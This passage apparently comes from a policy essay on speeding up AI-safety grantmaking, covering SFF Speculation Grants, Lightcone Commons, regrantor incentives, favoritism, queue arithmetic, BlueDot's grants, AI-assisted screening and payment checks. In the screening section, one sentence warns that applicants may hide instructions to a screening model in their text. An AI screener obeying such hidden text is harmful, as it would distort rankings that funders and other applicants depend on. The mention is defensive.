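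Speculators who serve as evaluators don't grade their own grants, because SFF removes their ratings before it settles their claims. They may still grade their colleagues' grants. SFF (2025) named nine of that year's twelve evaluators, and five of the nine were also on its public list of Speculators. A Speculator who has talked with the evaluators for years can predict their taste better than a newcomer can, and this may help grow a budget as much as good judgment does.

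### The fast grant as an entry ticket

The fast decision on a Speculation Grant is also the first stage of SFF's slower grant round, because only applicants who have received one are guaranteed a place in the round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can now admit other applications that arrived before the deadline if they evaluate those applications themselves, but a Speculation Grant remains the normal way in.

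SFF needs some filter. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by an evaluator in four SFF rounds, reports that more than 200 applications remained after this first stage in 2026. SFF expected each evaluator to work about 30 hours, or nine minutes per application if they looked at every one. The evaluator spent more time than SFF expected, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was breaking down.

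The drawback is that organizations with no urgent need have to apply for emergency funding. Some of the $20 million pool goes to applicants who could have waited for the round, and Speculators have to divide their attention between urgent requests and deciding who enters the round. A Speculation Grant is therefore weak evidence that an organization needed the money quickly or got it quickly.

The filter is generous in that a proposal needs only one supporter among about 40 people. But while the settlement lowers Speculators' budgets for funding weak applications, they face no penalty for passing over good ones, most of which never reach the evaluators who could point out the mistake. SFF could roughly estimate how many good applications are missed by adding 20 randomly chosen applications without a Speculation Grant to each round and counting how many the evaluators wanted to fund.

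### Direct grantors on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons has a simpler version of Speculation Grants. A funder can invite "direct grantors" and give each a budget for immediate grants. According to Lightcone Commons, these grantors can see every application on the platform by default. Projects can enter a round on equal terms without a direct grant, so the fast decision no longer filters them.

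The grantor gets repaid from the first dollars that the next round allocates to the same project. If a direct grantor gives $50,000, the possible results look like this:

| Next round allocates to the project | Grantee's total | Returned to the grantor's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| $120,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |

The grantee's total follows SFF's rule, but the most the grantor can automatically do is break even. Alice could turn $50,000 into $99,000 by impressing the evaluators, while a direct grantor gains no more from a project the evaluators love than from one they merely fund. A grantor who wants to keep their budget will therefore look for projects that seem sure to get at least $50,000 in the round. The grant then works like a bridging loan, which suits a founder who needs money now and would probably get it in two months anyway, but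 does less for unusual projects. Habryka tries to correct for this by encouraging funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out especially well, and to repay part of a grant that narrowly missed the cut.

Repayment also spreads the cost of a grant that one funder's grantor has already made. If a round backs the project, all the funders who support it share that cost. The one funder bears all of it if the round gives the project nothing.

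Funders who use the platform's payment service can choose among three levels of checking for these grants. They can review each grant themselves, have staff go through a short checklist, or have the money sent as soon as possible. The checklist seems the best default. It could include the quick test for possible harm discussed in the previous section, and it wouldn't reassess whether the project is any good. If a funder reviews every grant, the decision again depends on a second person, and the wait will depend on how busy that funder is.

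Lightcone Commons limited direct grants in its first round. For later rounds, Habryka aims to get most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

### The unilateralist's curse

The main objection to all these programs is that one person's approval is enough to fund a harmful project. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, whoever most overestimates its value decides whether it happens, so the group acts too often even if its members are sensible on average.

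Suppose each of 40 Speculators has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all 40 reject it is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the project has about an 87% chance of being funded.

Good projects that most people don't understand also benefit, by the same arithmetic. The table adds an unusual but good proposal that each grantor has a 20% chance of approving. All these probabilities are invented.

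| Who has to approve | Harmful project gets funded | Unusual good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One particular grantor | 5% | 20% |
| Two members of a panel of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| Any one of 10 grantors | 40% | 89% |
| Any two of 10 grantors | 9% | 62% |
| Any one of 40 grantors | 87% | 99.99% |
| Any two of 40 grantors | 60% | 99.9% |
| Any three of 40 grantors | 32% | 99% |

A panel of three would stop nearly every harmful project but also refuse 90% of the unusual good ones. With 40 grantors, requiring a second or third signature blocks many harmful projects and almost no good ones. This only works if all 40 read the application, which is unlikely when they have other jobs. If 10 read it, a second signature cuts a harmful project's chance of funding from 40% to 9%, but more than a quarter of the good projects lose their funding too. The applicant also has to wait for the second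 person to sign.

The chance of funding a harmful project is near its highest when speculators judge independently. Speculators often know each other and read the same forums, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they all judged identically, the harmful project would get funded 5% of the time. But the unusual good project would get funded only 20% of the time, and a funder would gain little from having 40 speculators.

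Some regrantors are also meant to fund projects that others have declined. Manifund tells them to look for projects that larger funders haven't noticed, have misjudged or can't support for reputational reasons. It gave a budget to Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview, partly so that he could support projects Longview might be unwilling to endorse publicly. Large funders do turn down good projects for bad reasons, but a regrantor who funds a project because cautious people refused it has to be confident about why they refused.

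#### Whether notice to other grantors helps

SFF's first safeguard is that Speculators tell each other what they decide. If the others hear about a grant before SFF pays it, someone who knows of a danger can speak up. If they hear only after payment, the notice mainly prevents a second person from funding the same project.

Notice would be more useful if it included refusals. Suppose a Speculator likes a proposal and starts out thinking that the harmful projects and unusual good ones in the table are equally common. Liking the proposal raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 80%. If the Speculator then learns that nine colleagues read it and passed, the chance falls to about 46%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend adjusting in this way, with each person treating the others' inaction as evidence. A Speculator can't do this without knowing whether the others rejected the proposal or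 never opened it. A log of who had read each application and declined it would supply that information without adding delay.

The log shouldn't give colleagues a veto. If each of 39 colleagues had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, and one objection were enough to block it, they would block it 86% of the time. Lightcone Commons doesn't let funders or evaluators block each other's grants, though it can refuse to process a grant through its own payment service.

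#### Whether smaller budgets and later review help

A Speculator who makes a bad grant should have less to spend next time. If Alice's $50,000 grant settled at zero, she would have $150,000 left, and four such grants would exhaust her budget. This limits the damage from someone who is repeatedly wrong, but not from a single disastrous grant. As the example above showed, a decent grant can also hide a worthless one when Tallinn is generous.

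A commenter on SFF's forum announcement found a more serious gap. If a settlement can't fall below zero, a Speculator who backs a harmful project loses no more than one who backs a useless one. Suppose there are 20 Speculation Grants of $50,000, and Tallinn replenishes the full $1 million. One project has a 10% chance of looking 20 times as valuable as each of the others and a 90% chance of looking harmful. If it succeeds, its settlement is about $513,000. Its expected settlement is about $51,000, slightly more than the $50,000 grant, even if the project does far more harm than good on average.

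SFF's description of the settlement sets an upper limit on a grant's value but doesn't mention negative values. If evaluators could settle the harmful outcome at minus $50,000, the expected settlement would fall to about $6,000 and the bet would no longer make sense. Few Speculators are likely to be this calculating about a budget they can't spend on themselves. But SFF could easily allow negative settlements, which would also show Speculators that it cares more about harm than about waste.

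Small grants limit some kinds of harm. A new lobbying group with $20,000 can't hire many people, and its grantor can decline to give more. But a small grant offers little protection when research could produce hazardous information, since a few thousand dollars may pay for the crucial experiment. Evaluators can later refuse further money and reduce the Speculator's budget, but by then the results may be public.

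These safeguards look adequate for projects whose worst likely result is wasted money, which probably include most grants for workshops, salaries and computing time. They are too weak for research on dangerous biology or on attacks against AI systems, where a funder should require a second signature even if that adds a week.

SFF made a similar addition to its slow process in 2026, when it invited nine outside organizations to form an advisory panel and asked for their views on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel can't veto anything, although SFF's earlier messages wrongly suggested it could. A version for fast grants would need two or three people who answer within a couple of days.

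### Favoritism and access

Knowing applicants already lets one person decide quickly, but it also makes it easy to fund friends. Young (2026) passed on reports in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that groups of friends had begun to perform for regrantors. Young, who is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, had heard at least one story of a regrantor choosing people they found attractive. These accounts are second-hand and include no names or numbers, so they can't show how common such behavior was, but it could have happened without anyone breaking a formal rule.

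Milder favoritism is partly built into the method. Manifund says a good regrant is often "local", meaning that it comes from the regrantor's own network. A regrantor who funds a former student may have excellent information that no committee has, or may just like the student. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, and probably hard for the regrantor too.

Committees have this problem too. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) decided by voting and discussion. In explaining why it funded a researcher at Cambridge, it wrote that several people its managers trusted had recommended the grant. For another grant, it cited a trusted academic's good impression. Committee members can at least question a colleague who seems too fond of an applicant.

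Having many grantors makes any one friendship less important. Suppose each grantor has a 2% chance of funding a stranger's application and a 30% chance of funding a friend's. With one grantor, the friend is 15 times as likely to get money. With 40 grantors who all read the application, a stranger succeeds 55% of the time, and someone who knows one of the 40 succeeds 68% of the time. But adding grantors to make access fairer also worsens the unilateralist's curse. A funder can offset some of this by asking for a second signature from someone who doesn't know the applicant.

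Funders have disagreed about whether to publish grantors' names. According to Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, FTX kept them private to avoid distorting the community. Chen respects the reasoning but suspects that the secrecy didn't really work. Secrecy probably hurts outsiders the most, because people close to a regrantor can often guess who has a budget. SFF lets each Speculator choose whether to be named. Its February 2025 list names 18 of about 40, with email addresses for six. Applicants can reach all the Speculators through the common form, but someone who already knows one can also explain the project in person.

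Publishing the reasons for each grant makes favoritism easier to spot, which is a good argument for Manifund's approach. Manifund also thinks early public comments from two regrantors helped the research group Timaeus raise more money from SFF. But regrantors can leave a friendship with an applicant out of their comments, so a funder should also ask them about friendships directly.

Young wants stricter reporting of conflicts of interest and suggests prediction markets on whether each Lightcone Commons evaluator will fail to declare an important one. Chen would like an "AI safety court" that hears complaints and publishes its verdicts. Both would take time to set up, and betting on someone's private relationships could also do harm. SFF could start by also asking Speculators how well they know the applicant. After a few rounds, it could compare how evaluators rated grants to friends, acquaintances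 and strangers. If grants to friends did clearly better, knowing the applicant probably helps Speculators choose, but if they did worse, SFF would have evidence of favoritism without having to accuse anyone. The comparison would work best if the evaluators weren't friends of the same people.

### The recommendation SFF withdrew

SFF published the results of its 2026 Main Round on September 30. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. According to the explanation Manifund quotes, SFF learned of public statements by Wentworth after the announcement and found them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount, but Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant.

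Critics of fast grants can point to a case in which one Speculator's approval committed SFF to funding a person. Months later, SFF wanted nothing to do with that person but could withhold only the money it hadn't sent.

Yet the slow process hadn't caught the problem either. The round took months and involved twelve evaluators, but its recommendation lasted three days. Evaluators who have minutes for most applications are unlikely to search through everything an applicant has said in public. It's also unclear whether they could have found anything, because the explanation gives the time SFF noticed the statements but not the time Wentworth made them. If the statements were new, no review before September 30 would have found them.

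The case is therefore weak evidence on whether one person judges worse than twelve, but it shows the value of paying in two parts. If a Speculation Grant is $50,000 and the round recommends $250,000 in total, SFF can keep 80% of the money when something goes wrong after the first payment, whereas it could keep nothing if the first grant covered the whole amount. A funder that worries about its reputation can let one person quickly approve a few months of salary and leave the rest to the round.

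The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also funds work on AI risk, once sent an applicant a letter of intent but rejected the proposal before signing a contract or paying anything. FLI explained that the letter had never been binding. This approach protected FLI's money better than SFF's method did, but a letter of intent gives the applicant no money to live on.

SFF's published settlement rules don't cover a recommendation it withdraws after a round. Because the evaluators had backed Wentworth's application, the Speculator who funded it may well have gained budget from a grant that SFF later disowned. That would be reasonable if nobody could have known about the statements in time. But if they were already public when the Speculator approved the grant, SFF would be rewarding the Speculator for missing them, because the evaluators missed them too.

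## Running a fast open call or a frequent round

A funder running an open call has to answer everyone who applies, whereas a grantor with a personal budget can leave an application unanswered. For most of the time an applicant waits, nobody is reading the application. A funder can therefore save weeks without spending less time reading applications, provided it knows what causes the delays.

### Two formulas for waiting

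In a steady queue, where about as many applications arrive each week as the staff decide,

average wait = applications in the backlog ÷ decisions per week

If a funder has 300 applications waiting and decides 25 a week, the average wait is 12 weeks, even if each application needs only two hours of work. If 30 arrive each week instead of 25, the backlog grows to 560 within a year and the wait to about 22 weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund had this kind of backlog when applications arrived faster than its part-time managers could handle them.

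By the same arithmetic, a backlog is cheap to reduce once applications arrive at a steady rate. Suppose the funder pays for ten extra decisions a week for 20 weeks. That cuts the backlog from 300 applications to 100 and the wait to four weeks, and the wait stays there when the funder returns to 25 decisions a week. At two hours per application and $100 an hour, this costs $40,000, and no application gets less attention than before. Staff can also lower the average wait by answering the easy refusals first, but this delays the harder cases, so somebody should track the oldest pending application.

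A grant round works differently. If people apply whenever they are ready,

average wait = half the interval between rounds + time from cutoff to decision

Under Habryka's quarterly launch plan for Lightcone Commons, the average applicant would have waited a month and a half for the cutoff and then another two months for the decision, or three and a half months in total. Monthly rounds with a cutoff three weeks before the decision would cut this to about five weeks.

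| Round | Interval | Cutoff to decision | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons, launch plan | 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| Lightcone Commons, monthly with a three-week cutoff | 1 month | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Foresight Institute, late 2025 | 3 months | 8 weeks | 14–15 weeks | 21 weeks |
| SFF 2026 Main Round | 1 year | 23 weeks | 49 weeks | 75 weeks |

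The Foresight row comes from the Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which had four deadlines a year and aimed to decide within eight weeks of each. SFF holds its main round once a year, so a project that is ready at a random time waits almost a year on average, unless it gets a Speculation Grant first. Applicants who submit on the last day wait only the 23 weeks after applying, but their projects may have been ready long before.

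Habryka hopes for an average decision time of two to three weeks, which monthly rounds alone won't achieve. They would average three weeks only if the cutoff fell six days before the decision, and they can't average two weeks because the average applicant waits half a month to reach a cutoff. Rounds every two weeks, with a cutoff one week before the decision, would be fast enough. Direct grants might be too, but only for the people who get them, because a direct grantor can approve a grant within days while everyone else still waits for the round. Habryka's hope looks realistic for successful applicants but less so for the rest.

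More frequent rounds also add to evaluators' work. Habryka expects evaluators to spend at least 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round, after spending longer at the start. If each monthly round took as long, they would spend 240 to 360 hours a year instead of 80 to 120. Monthly rounds should take less time than that, since evaluators only have to add new applications to a list they have already ranked by priority.

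The share of applicants who deserve a grant also varies more in small rounds. If a tenth deserve one on average and 100 apply each month, the number of deserving applicants will often be anywhere from 7 to 13. A funder that insists on ten grants a month will refuse good projects in some months and fund weak ones in others. It does better to keep the same standard every month and carry over unspent money.

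### Limiting who may apply

A funder can decide faster by limiting who can apply, because it then has fewer applications to process. In 2024, BlueDot gave project grants only to participants and facilitators on its current courses, and tried to reply within two working days. Staff presumably knew many of these people or could ask someone who did. But the rule excluded capable people outside those courses.

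BlueDot has since opened its Rapid Grants to anyone, though people from its courses and the wider AI safety community are still more likely to receive one. This softer limit is probably better, because the funder still considers outsiders with good evidence and can use what it already knows about the other applicants.

For legal reasons, BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. A funder with such limits should list the excluded places where applicants will see them before they start writing.

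The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) limits are harder on new projects. SFF can't recommend money to individuals unless they have signed an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying, and it can normally recommend money to companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. These rules save checks after approval, but applicants must do the legal work before they know whether they will be funded, so most of it is wasted. Suppose arranging a sponsor takes ten hours and one applicant in five succeeds. For every grant, applicants then spend 50 hours on agreements, 40 of them for projects that get no money from the round. A funder could instead wait to ask for the sponsor's name until it wants to make the grant.

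### Shortening the form

Lightcone Commons asks applicants four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistical details. SFF's form is much longer. An evaluator from its 2026 round called it exceptionally long and thought it kept promising projects from applying (*SFF is very suboptimal*, 2026). The extra length didn't give evaluators more information to use either, since this evaluator believed they had read no application in full and reported that colleagues often worked from AI summaries.

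Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications to compete with the careful ones. This is a reasonable worry for a funder whose evaluators are already overloaded. But it depends on a long form being laborious to fill in, and that is less and less true. Anyone can now have a language model turn half a page of notes into fifteen pages of fluent answers. The evaluators still have to get through the fifteen pages. (A commenter used to NIH applications of over 100 pages found SFF's form easy by comparison, though full of near-duplicate questions.)

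Asking applicants for more work only as they advance avoids most of this. In 2026 Coefficient Giving ran an open call for organizations that help people into high-impact careers, a wider field than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports 474 applications, of which 111 went on to an in-depth second review. Its careers fund is funding 28 organizations, and its other funds expect to support up to 16 more. An applicant's chance of funding was therefore at most about 9% at the start and 40% after the first stage, when the extra work was required.

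Suppose a full application takes 20 hours, two of which go to a first-stage form. If all 474 applicants had written the full version, they would have spent 9,480 hours. With two stages, they spend 2,946, less than a third of that. The second stage adds a wait of perhaps two weeks while finalists write, but the 363 applicants who aren't finalists get their answer sooner.

A 300-word application disadvantages people who explain themselves badly at that length and projects whose merit lies in technical detail. A funder can let applicants attach existing writing without requiring reviewers to read it at the first stage.

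### BlueDot's high-volume program

BlueDot's first 77 Rapid Grants totaled just over $50,000, about $650 each. Most of the money paid for computing time and access to AI models for people running tests or repeating published safety research. Staff then noticed that some of the best grants were for other things, and widened the program to include events, community building and bets on talented people. In some cases, they had approached a person and suggested applying.

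The program has made more than 1,300 grants, and the average wait is still about five days, in line with the target staff set when the ceiling was half as high. Unlike most funders in the field, it has grown a great deal without slowing down.

The criteria explain part of this. Early on, reviewers looked for concrete work in progress, a specific cost that was holding it up, and a reason to think the work mattered. They could check the first from a link to code or a draft and the second from a price, so only the third took much judgment. BlueDot now looks for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress, and a clear role for the money. It also accepts people who want time to explore something new. These changes let in more beginners but give reviewers less to check.

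Funders can also save time by considering calls with applicants only for requests above $5,000, as BlueDot planned early on, because scheduling a call can easily add several days. With an average grant of about $3,200, most requests would probably fall below that threshold.

Larger requests go through separate programs. The form for a Career Transition Grant takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot wants to see concrete recent action as well as an intention to enter the field. The move can be possible without the grant, but reviewers ask what the money would change, such as the move's timing or ambition. They learn more from this than from asking whether applicants "need" the money, because everyone says yes to that.

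BlueDot had also made 19 Seed Grants worth $1.5 million. Rapid Grants make up 92% of the grants across its four programs but only 36% of the money. A single queue would have mixed more than a thousand requests for a few thousand dollars each with the few that need a month of thought. Staff can redirect applicants who pick the wrong program, so they don't have to start again.

BlueDot's weak point is that its program pages give the number of grants but not the number of applications, so outsiders can't tell whether five days is enough time to choose well or whether BlueDot approves most applicants. At $3,200 a grant, approving most applicants may be the right policy anyway.

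### Screening, and what AI can do there

Screening takes a minute or two per application and saves more time than it takes if the evaluation that follows is long. In grantmaking.ai's July 2026 round, it removed about a quarter of the 581 applications. If each of the three reviewers would otherwise have spent ten minutes on each of those, screening saved each reviewer about 24 hours of evaluation.

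A language model could do some of this work. A funder can test one with a backtest, in which the model shortlists old applications without seeing the outcomes and the funder counts how many past winners it would have dropped. Stanford has run such a backtest on more than 200 applications. That sample is useful for finding gross errors but small for measuring rare misses. If 20 of 200 past applications were winners and the model shortlisted all 20, its true rate of missing winners could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

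A backtest also treats the old decisions as correct. Because reviewers agree with each other so little, a model that reproduces their decisions also reproduces their personal tastes and mistakes. It may be especially likely to reject the kinds of unusual applications they rejected.

Using the model to rank applications is safer than using it to reject them. Suppose staff read the 290 of the 581 applications that the model ranks highest, plus a random 29 of the rest. At ten minutes per application, this saves each reader about 44 hours. If one of the 29 is fundable, there are probably around ten more among the unread applications, and the funder should read the rest to find them. A funder that isn't ready to leave any unread can have staff read them all in the model's order, so that strong applicants hear back first. This saves no reading time but doesn't reduce scrutiny.

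Humans have other reasons to keep reading applications themselves. Applicants will learn what the model scores highly, and some may hide instructions to it in their text. SFF's evaluators used a good deal of AI help in 2026, and in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* one of them thought the tools helped a lot. *SFF is very suboptimal* complained that summaries stood in for applications that were too long to read. A four-question form would have made many of those summaries unnecessary.

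#### Applications written by AI

Funders receive more applications when drafting is easier, and by the first formula this means longer waits if staffing stays fixed. SFF's main round grew from about 120 proposals in 2025 to about 200 in 2026. AI drafting may have contributed, but so may larger budgets and a growing field, and nobody seems to have measured their separate effects.

After one researcher submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, the NIH limited each lead researcher to six a year from September 2025. It also refuses applications substantially written by AI. The cap is easy to enforce, but the ban is not, because software that detects AI text makes mistakes. The ban is likely to do the most harm to applicants who use a model to correct their English.

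SFC's long form is another response, but it probably won't work. Good prose was already weak evidence that an applicant thinks clearly, and it is weaker now that models can write it. It seems more promising to ask for things a model can't supply, such as a link to finished work, the name of someone who has supervised the applicant, or ten minutes on a call. BlueDot already does this by requiring evidence of progress.

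In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander wrote that a few of the 654 applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions that form or grow in conversations with a chatbot, and urged them to get help. Proposals from such applicants can be long and confident, and a tired screener may mistake them for technical work that is merely hard to follow.

### Evaluating in two weeks

After screening, grantmaking.ai's reviewers had 438 applications left. Manifund, which handled the payments, said the plan was to have a priority deadline of July 13 and make final decisions by July 28. If all three reviewers had spent ten minutes on each application, each would have needed 73 hours, or nearly five hours a day for 15 days. Assigning one reviewer to each application would have cut this to about 24 hours each. Reviewers could also start on early applications before the deadline, and a funder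 has good reason to do this because it leaves fewer to read afterward.

The round funded about 6% of applicants, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Individuals could apply without a legal entity. People could still apply after the deadline while money remained, but they weren't promised a decision date.

Much of the process was public. The reviewers were Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training program MATS, Gavin Leech of the research firm Arb, and Marcus Abramovitch of the Falcon Fund. Leech had said publicly that he liked critiques, evaluations and "weird maybe-cool ideas", so applicants could judge in advance whether any reviewer was likely to be interested. Grantees promised to publish progress reports every quarter, which let the next funder see who delivered. A private round doesn't provide that information.

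Refused applicants also got a second chance with little extra work. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and let the applicants edit them. Sharing applications this way may save founders more time than any single funder could by shortening its own form.

#### Fewer meetings

The NIH also reduced review work to clear a backlog after the US government's 2025 funding lapse. According to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, panels now discuss only 30–35% of applications, down from about half. The middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed" and can still receive funding. Reviewers still write critiques of every application, but staff no longer write a narrative summary of each discussion.

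For a panel with 80 applications and 15 minutes for each discussion, this would cut the meeting from ten hours to about six and a half. Cutting discussion seems good, because the simulated panels described earlier suggest that it mostly makes the members of a panel agree more with each other. An AI safety funder could go further and meet only about applications on which its readers disagree sharply, or which one of them suspects could cause harm.

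#### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, every applicant also reviews some of the other applications. In a study with the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, this cut decision time by more than half. The funder doesn't have to search for reviewers, which took UKRI so much time in 2020, and a surge in applications can't overwhelm the process because the number of reviewers grows with it.

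If the 581 applicants to grantmaking.ai had each read five other applications, they could have produced 2,905 readings in one week. If they agreed with each other about as well as the Norwegian experts did, five readings of an application would have a combined reliability of about 0.60, compared with 0.23 for one. They might well agree less, because many people with a first project have never judged someone else's.

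The burden moves to the applicants, who each spend two and a half hours on five half-hour readings, ten times as long as BlueDot's form takes to fill in. That is too much work for a $3,000 grant but reasonable for a $100,000 one.

Applicants also compete with the people they judge. In a big round, a dishonest reviewer gains little. With 33 grants among 581 applicants, the five projects that the reviewer marks down would include a likely winner only about a quarter of the time, and the grant would then go to whoever ranked 34th, who is unlikely to be the reviewer. Cheating is more tempting in a round of 20 applicants. A funder can compare each reviewer's scores with the others' and ignore those from anyone who marks down every rival.

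The need for secrecy is the more serious obstacle in AI safety. Few founders will want competitors to read an unpublished idea, and a proposal that might contain hazardous information shouldn't go to five strangers. Staff need to review those applications separately. For ordinary workshops, courses and research projects, distributed review seems well worth trying.

### Deciding with the S-Process

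A funding round has to turn evaluators' opinions into grant amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does this with the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation", according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing the value of the next dollar at every level of funding.

Suppose an evaluator has $160,000 to allocate between two projects. The first dollar to project A is worth 1, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to 0 at $200,000. The first dollar to project B is worth 0.5, and the value also falls steadily to 0 at $200,000. The software gives the first $100,000 to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. It then splits the rest so that the next dollar is worth the same to either project, which means giving B $2 for every $1 it gives A. A ends up with $120,000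 and B with $40,000.

With several evaluators, the software lets them take turns, each giving to the best opportunity that remains after what the others have already given. A project that one evaluator loves can get money even if all the others are indifferent. This should be quick because the evaluators don't have to persuade each other or negotiate a joint list.

The curves are easy to get wrong, though. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, describes a colleague whose curves assigned zero value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and who changed them after an objection. Someone who thought they might be that colleague replied that the figures had made more sense in context. Either way, the software would have converted the curves into grant amounts without anyone having to defend them.

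The bigger cause of delay is that the funders don't settle the total budget, or how much of it each evaluator directs, until the very end. Until then, even the evaluators have little idea what an applicant will get. SFF could still give some founders an answer halfway through the round. It could tell them if none of the twelve evaluators sees any value in their project, or if the project would get at least $50,000 under any plausible budget.

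#### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had planned most of the 161 days between its April deadline and its September results. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* had promised recommendations in September, and they came on the last day of the month.

Little of that time went into reading applications. SFF expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours, so the twelve would have worked 360 hours, or under two hours for each of the 200 applications. Even if each had spent three times as long, the work would have taken four and a half weeks at 20 hours a week, or 18 weeks at five hours a week, which is much closer to what happened. Evaluators with other jobs may prefer the slower pace, but it doesn't give applicants any extra scrutiny. SFF could pay evaluators to clear a month of their schedules in advance.

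Some of the required hours did little good either. Evaluators had one hour to skim 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each, and score their interest in each from 0 to 4. The critical evaluator found this impossible, and software bugs made it worse at first. SFC answered that the bug blocked three proposals and was fixed a day after someone reported it, and that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 applications. It added that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so not all urgent cases had to wait for the round.

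Evaluators also objected to unclear rules. SFF had tried out eligibility policies, including some meant to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. The critical evaluator thought these policies wasted evaluation time. A colleague from the same round agreed and added that SFF had suggested saying nothing about their biggest concern until it settled its policy in September.

In September, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC also blamed "internal confusion" for early messages that wrongly said the new advisory panel had a veto. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the confusion. SFC itself can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit.

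The panel did add scrutiny, unlike the confusion around it, and it focused on the right cases by reviewing only proposals whose effects people disputed. Its members include the Center for AI Safety and the research organization FAR AI. SFC chose them from groups it had worked with or recommended for funding, and looked especially for groups active in the same areas as the applicants, so some may compete with the projects they judge. SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive or negative, but not who gave them. Anonymity makes it easier for members to be frank, but it also prevents evaluators from giving less weight to a rival's opinion. SFC could ask members to abstain when they compete with an applicant for money or staff.

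A funder that wants such a panel should decide what powers it will have before the round opens, and consult it while the evaluators are still reading applications, so that it doesn't make applicants wait longer.

Lightcone Commons has kept the curves but dropped much of the surrounding procedure. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and can stick to fields they know. This should make monthly rounds manageable for them, but an application outside every evaluator's field may not get a proper reading. A week before the decision, the screening team could flag any project that no evaluator has opened and assign it to someone.

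### Sending the answer

Small funders often hold back refusals until they have finished the whole round, because they might need a reserve list or dread the replies. There is no good reason to do this for clearly unsuccessful applications, since a decision doesn't help applicants until they hear it.

SFF does better here than you'd expect from its 161 days. Applicants who don't get a Speculation Grant hear back after that program's cutoff, which is two weeks after the round's deadline, so most of those who never entered the 2026 round could stop waiting in May. The message isn't quite final, because a Speculator may still approve the request later. SFF gives no feedback to applicants it refuses. This is understandable, since spending fifteen minutes commenting on each of 200 applications would take 50 hours, but a line such as "outside our scope" or "we couldn't judge the technical claim"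 takes seconds to write and can help a founder decide whether to try again.

The Astralis Foundation's 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, sought work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis told applicants to expect a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, "perhaps much sooner", after filling in a form that took under an hour. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call had a closing date, but Astralis assessed applications as they came in, so early applicants didn't have to wait for late ones. If Astralis kept to this schedule, it decided on large grants about as fast as the Transformative AI Fund hopes to decide on small ones.

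## From approval to payment

Before a funder can pay out an approved grant, somebody has to confirm who the recipient is, whether the law allows the payment and which bank account it should go to. Coefficient Giving is unusual in publishing how long this takes. In 2024 its median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities. It was 40 days for foreign nonprofits other than universities, 50 for US universities and 76 for foreign universities.

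The grantee does little work during that time and mostly waits. For a simple grant to a US charity, Open Philanthropy estimated that answering the logistics email took about an hour and the outside partner's approval another one or two. If a funder with these payment times decided in five days, a foreign nonprofit would get its money after 45 days. Deciding in two days instead would only cut that to 42.

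New organizations probably wait longer than the median times. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the legal checks on an international nonprofit commonly take 45 to 90 days, which is longer than the 40-day median for the whole step. The median is likely lower because some established organizations already have a certificate showing that they are equivalent to a US charity, and Coefficient can buy a copy. A new organization has to start from the beginning, and a project without a legal entity first has to create one or find a fiscal sponsor.

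Founders can't safely start spending during this period either. At Coefficient, a grant doesn't cover costs from before its start date, which by default is the day the last party signs. A founder who rents an office after approval but before the last signature may have to pay that rent personally, unless Coefficient has agreed to an earlier start date.

### The checks in order

The first check is on identity and sanctions. When Coefficient sends money abroad, it compares the names of key staff and board members with the US government's sanctions lists. BlueDot's country exclusions apply to all its grants, so a founder in India is ineligible for both Rapid Grants and Seed Grants.

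Coefficient then checks the grantee's legal status. For a US charity, this usually only means looking it up in the IRS database. Coefficient can also fund organizations without tax-exempt status, but they must be legally formed, and the checks are more demanding.

A charity then has to establish that the work serves a charitable purpose. This is usually easy for a research project or a course and harder for a company's product or a campaign to change a law. The charity also has to ask about conflicts of interest, such as a recipient related to a trustee or a major donor.

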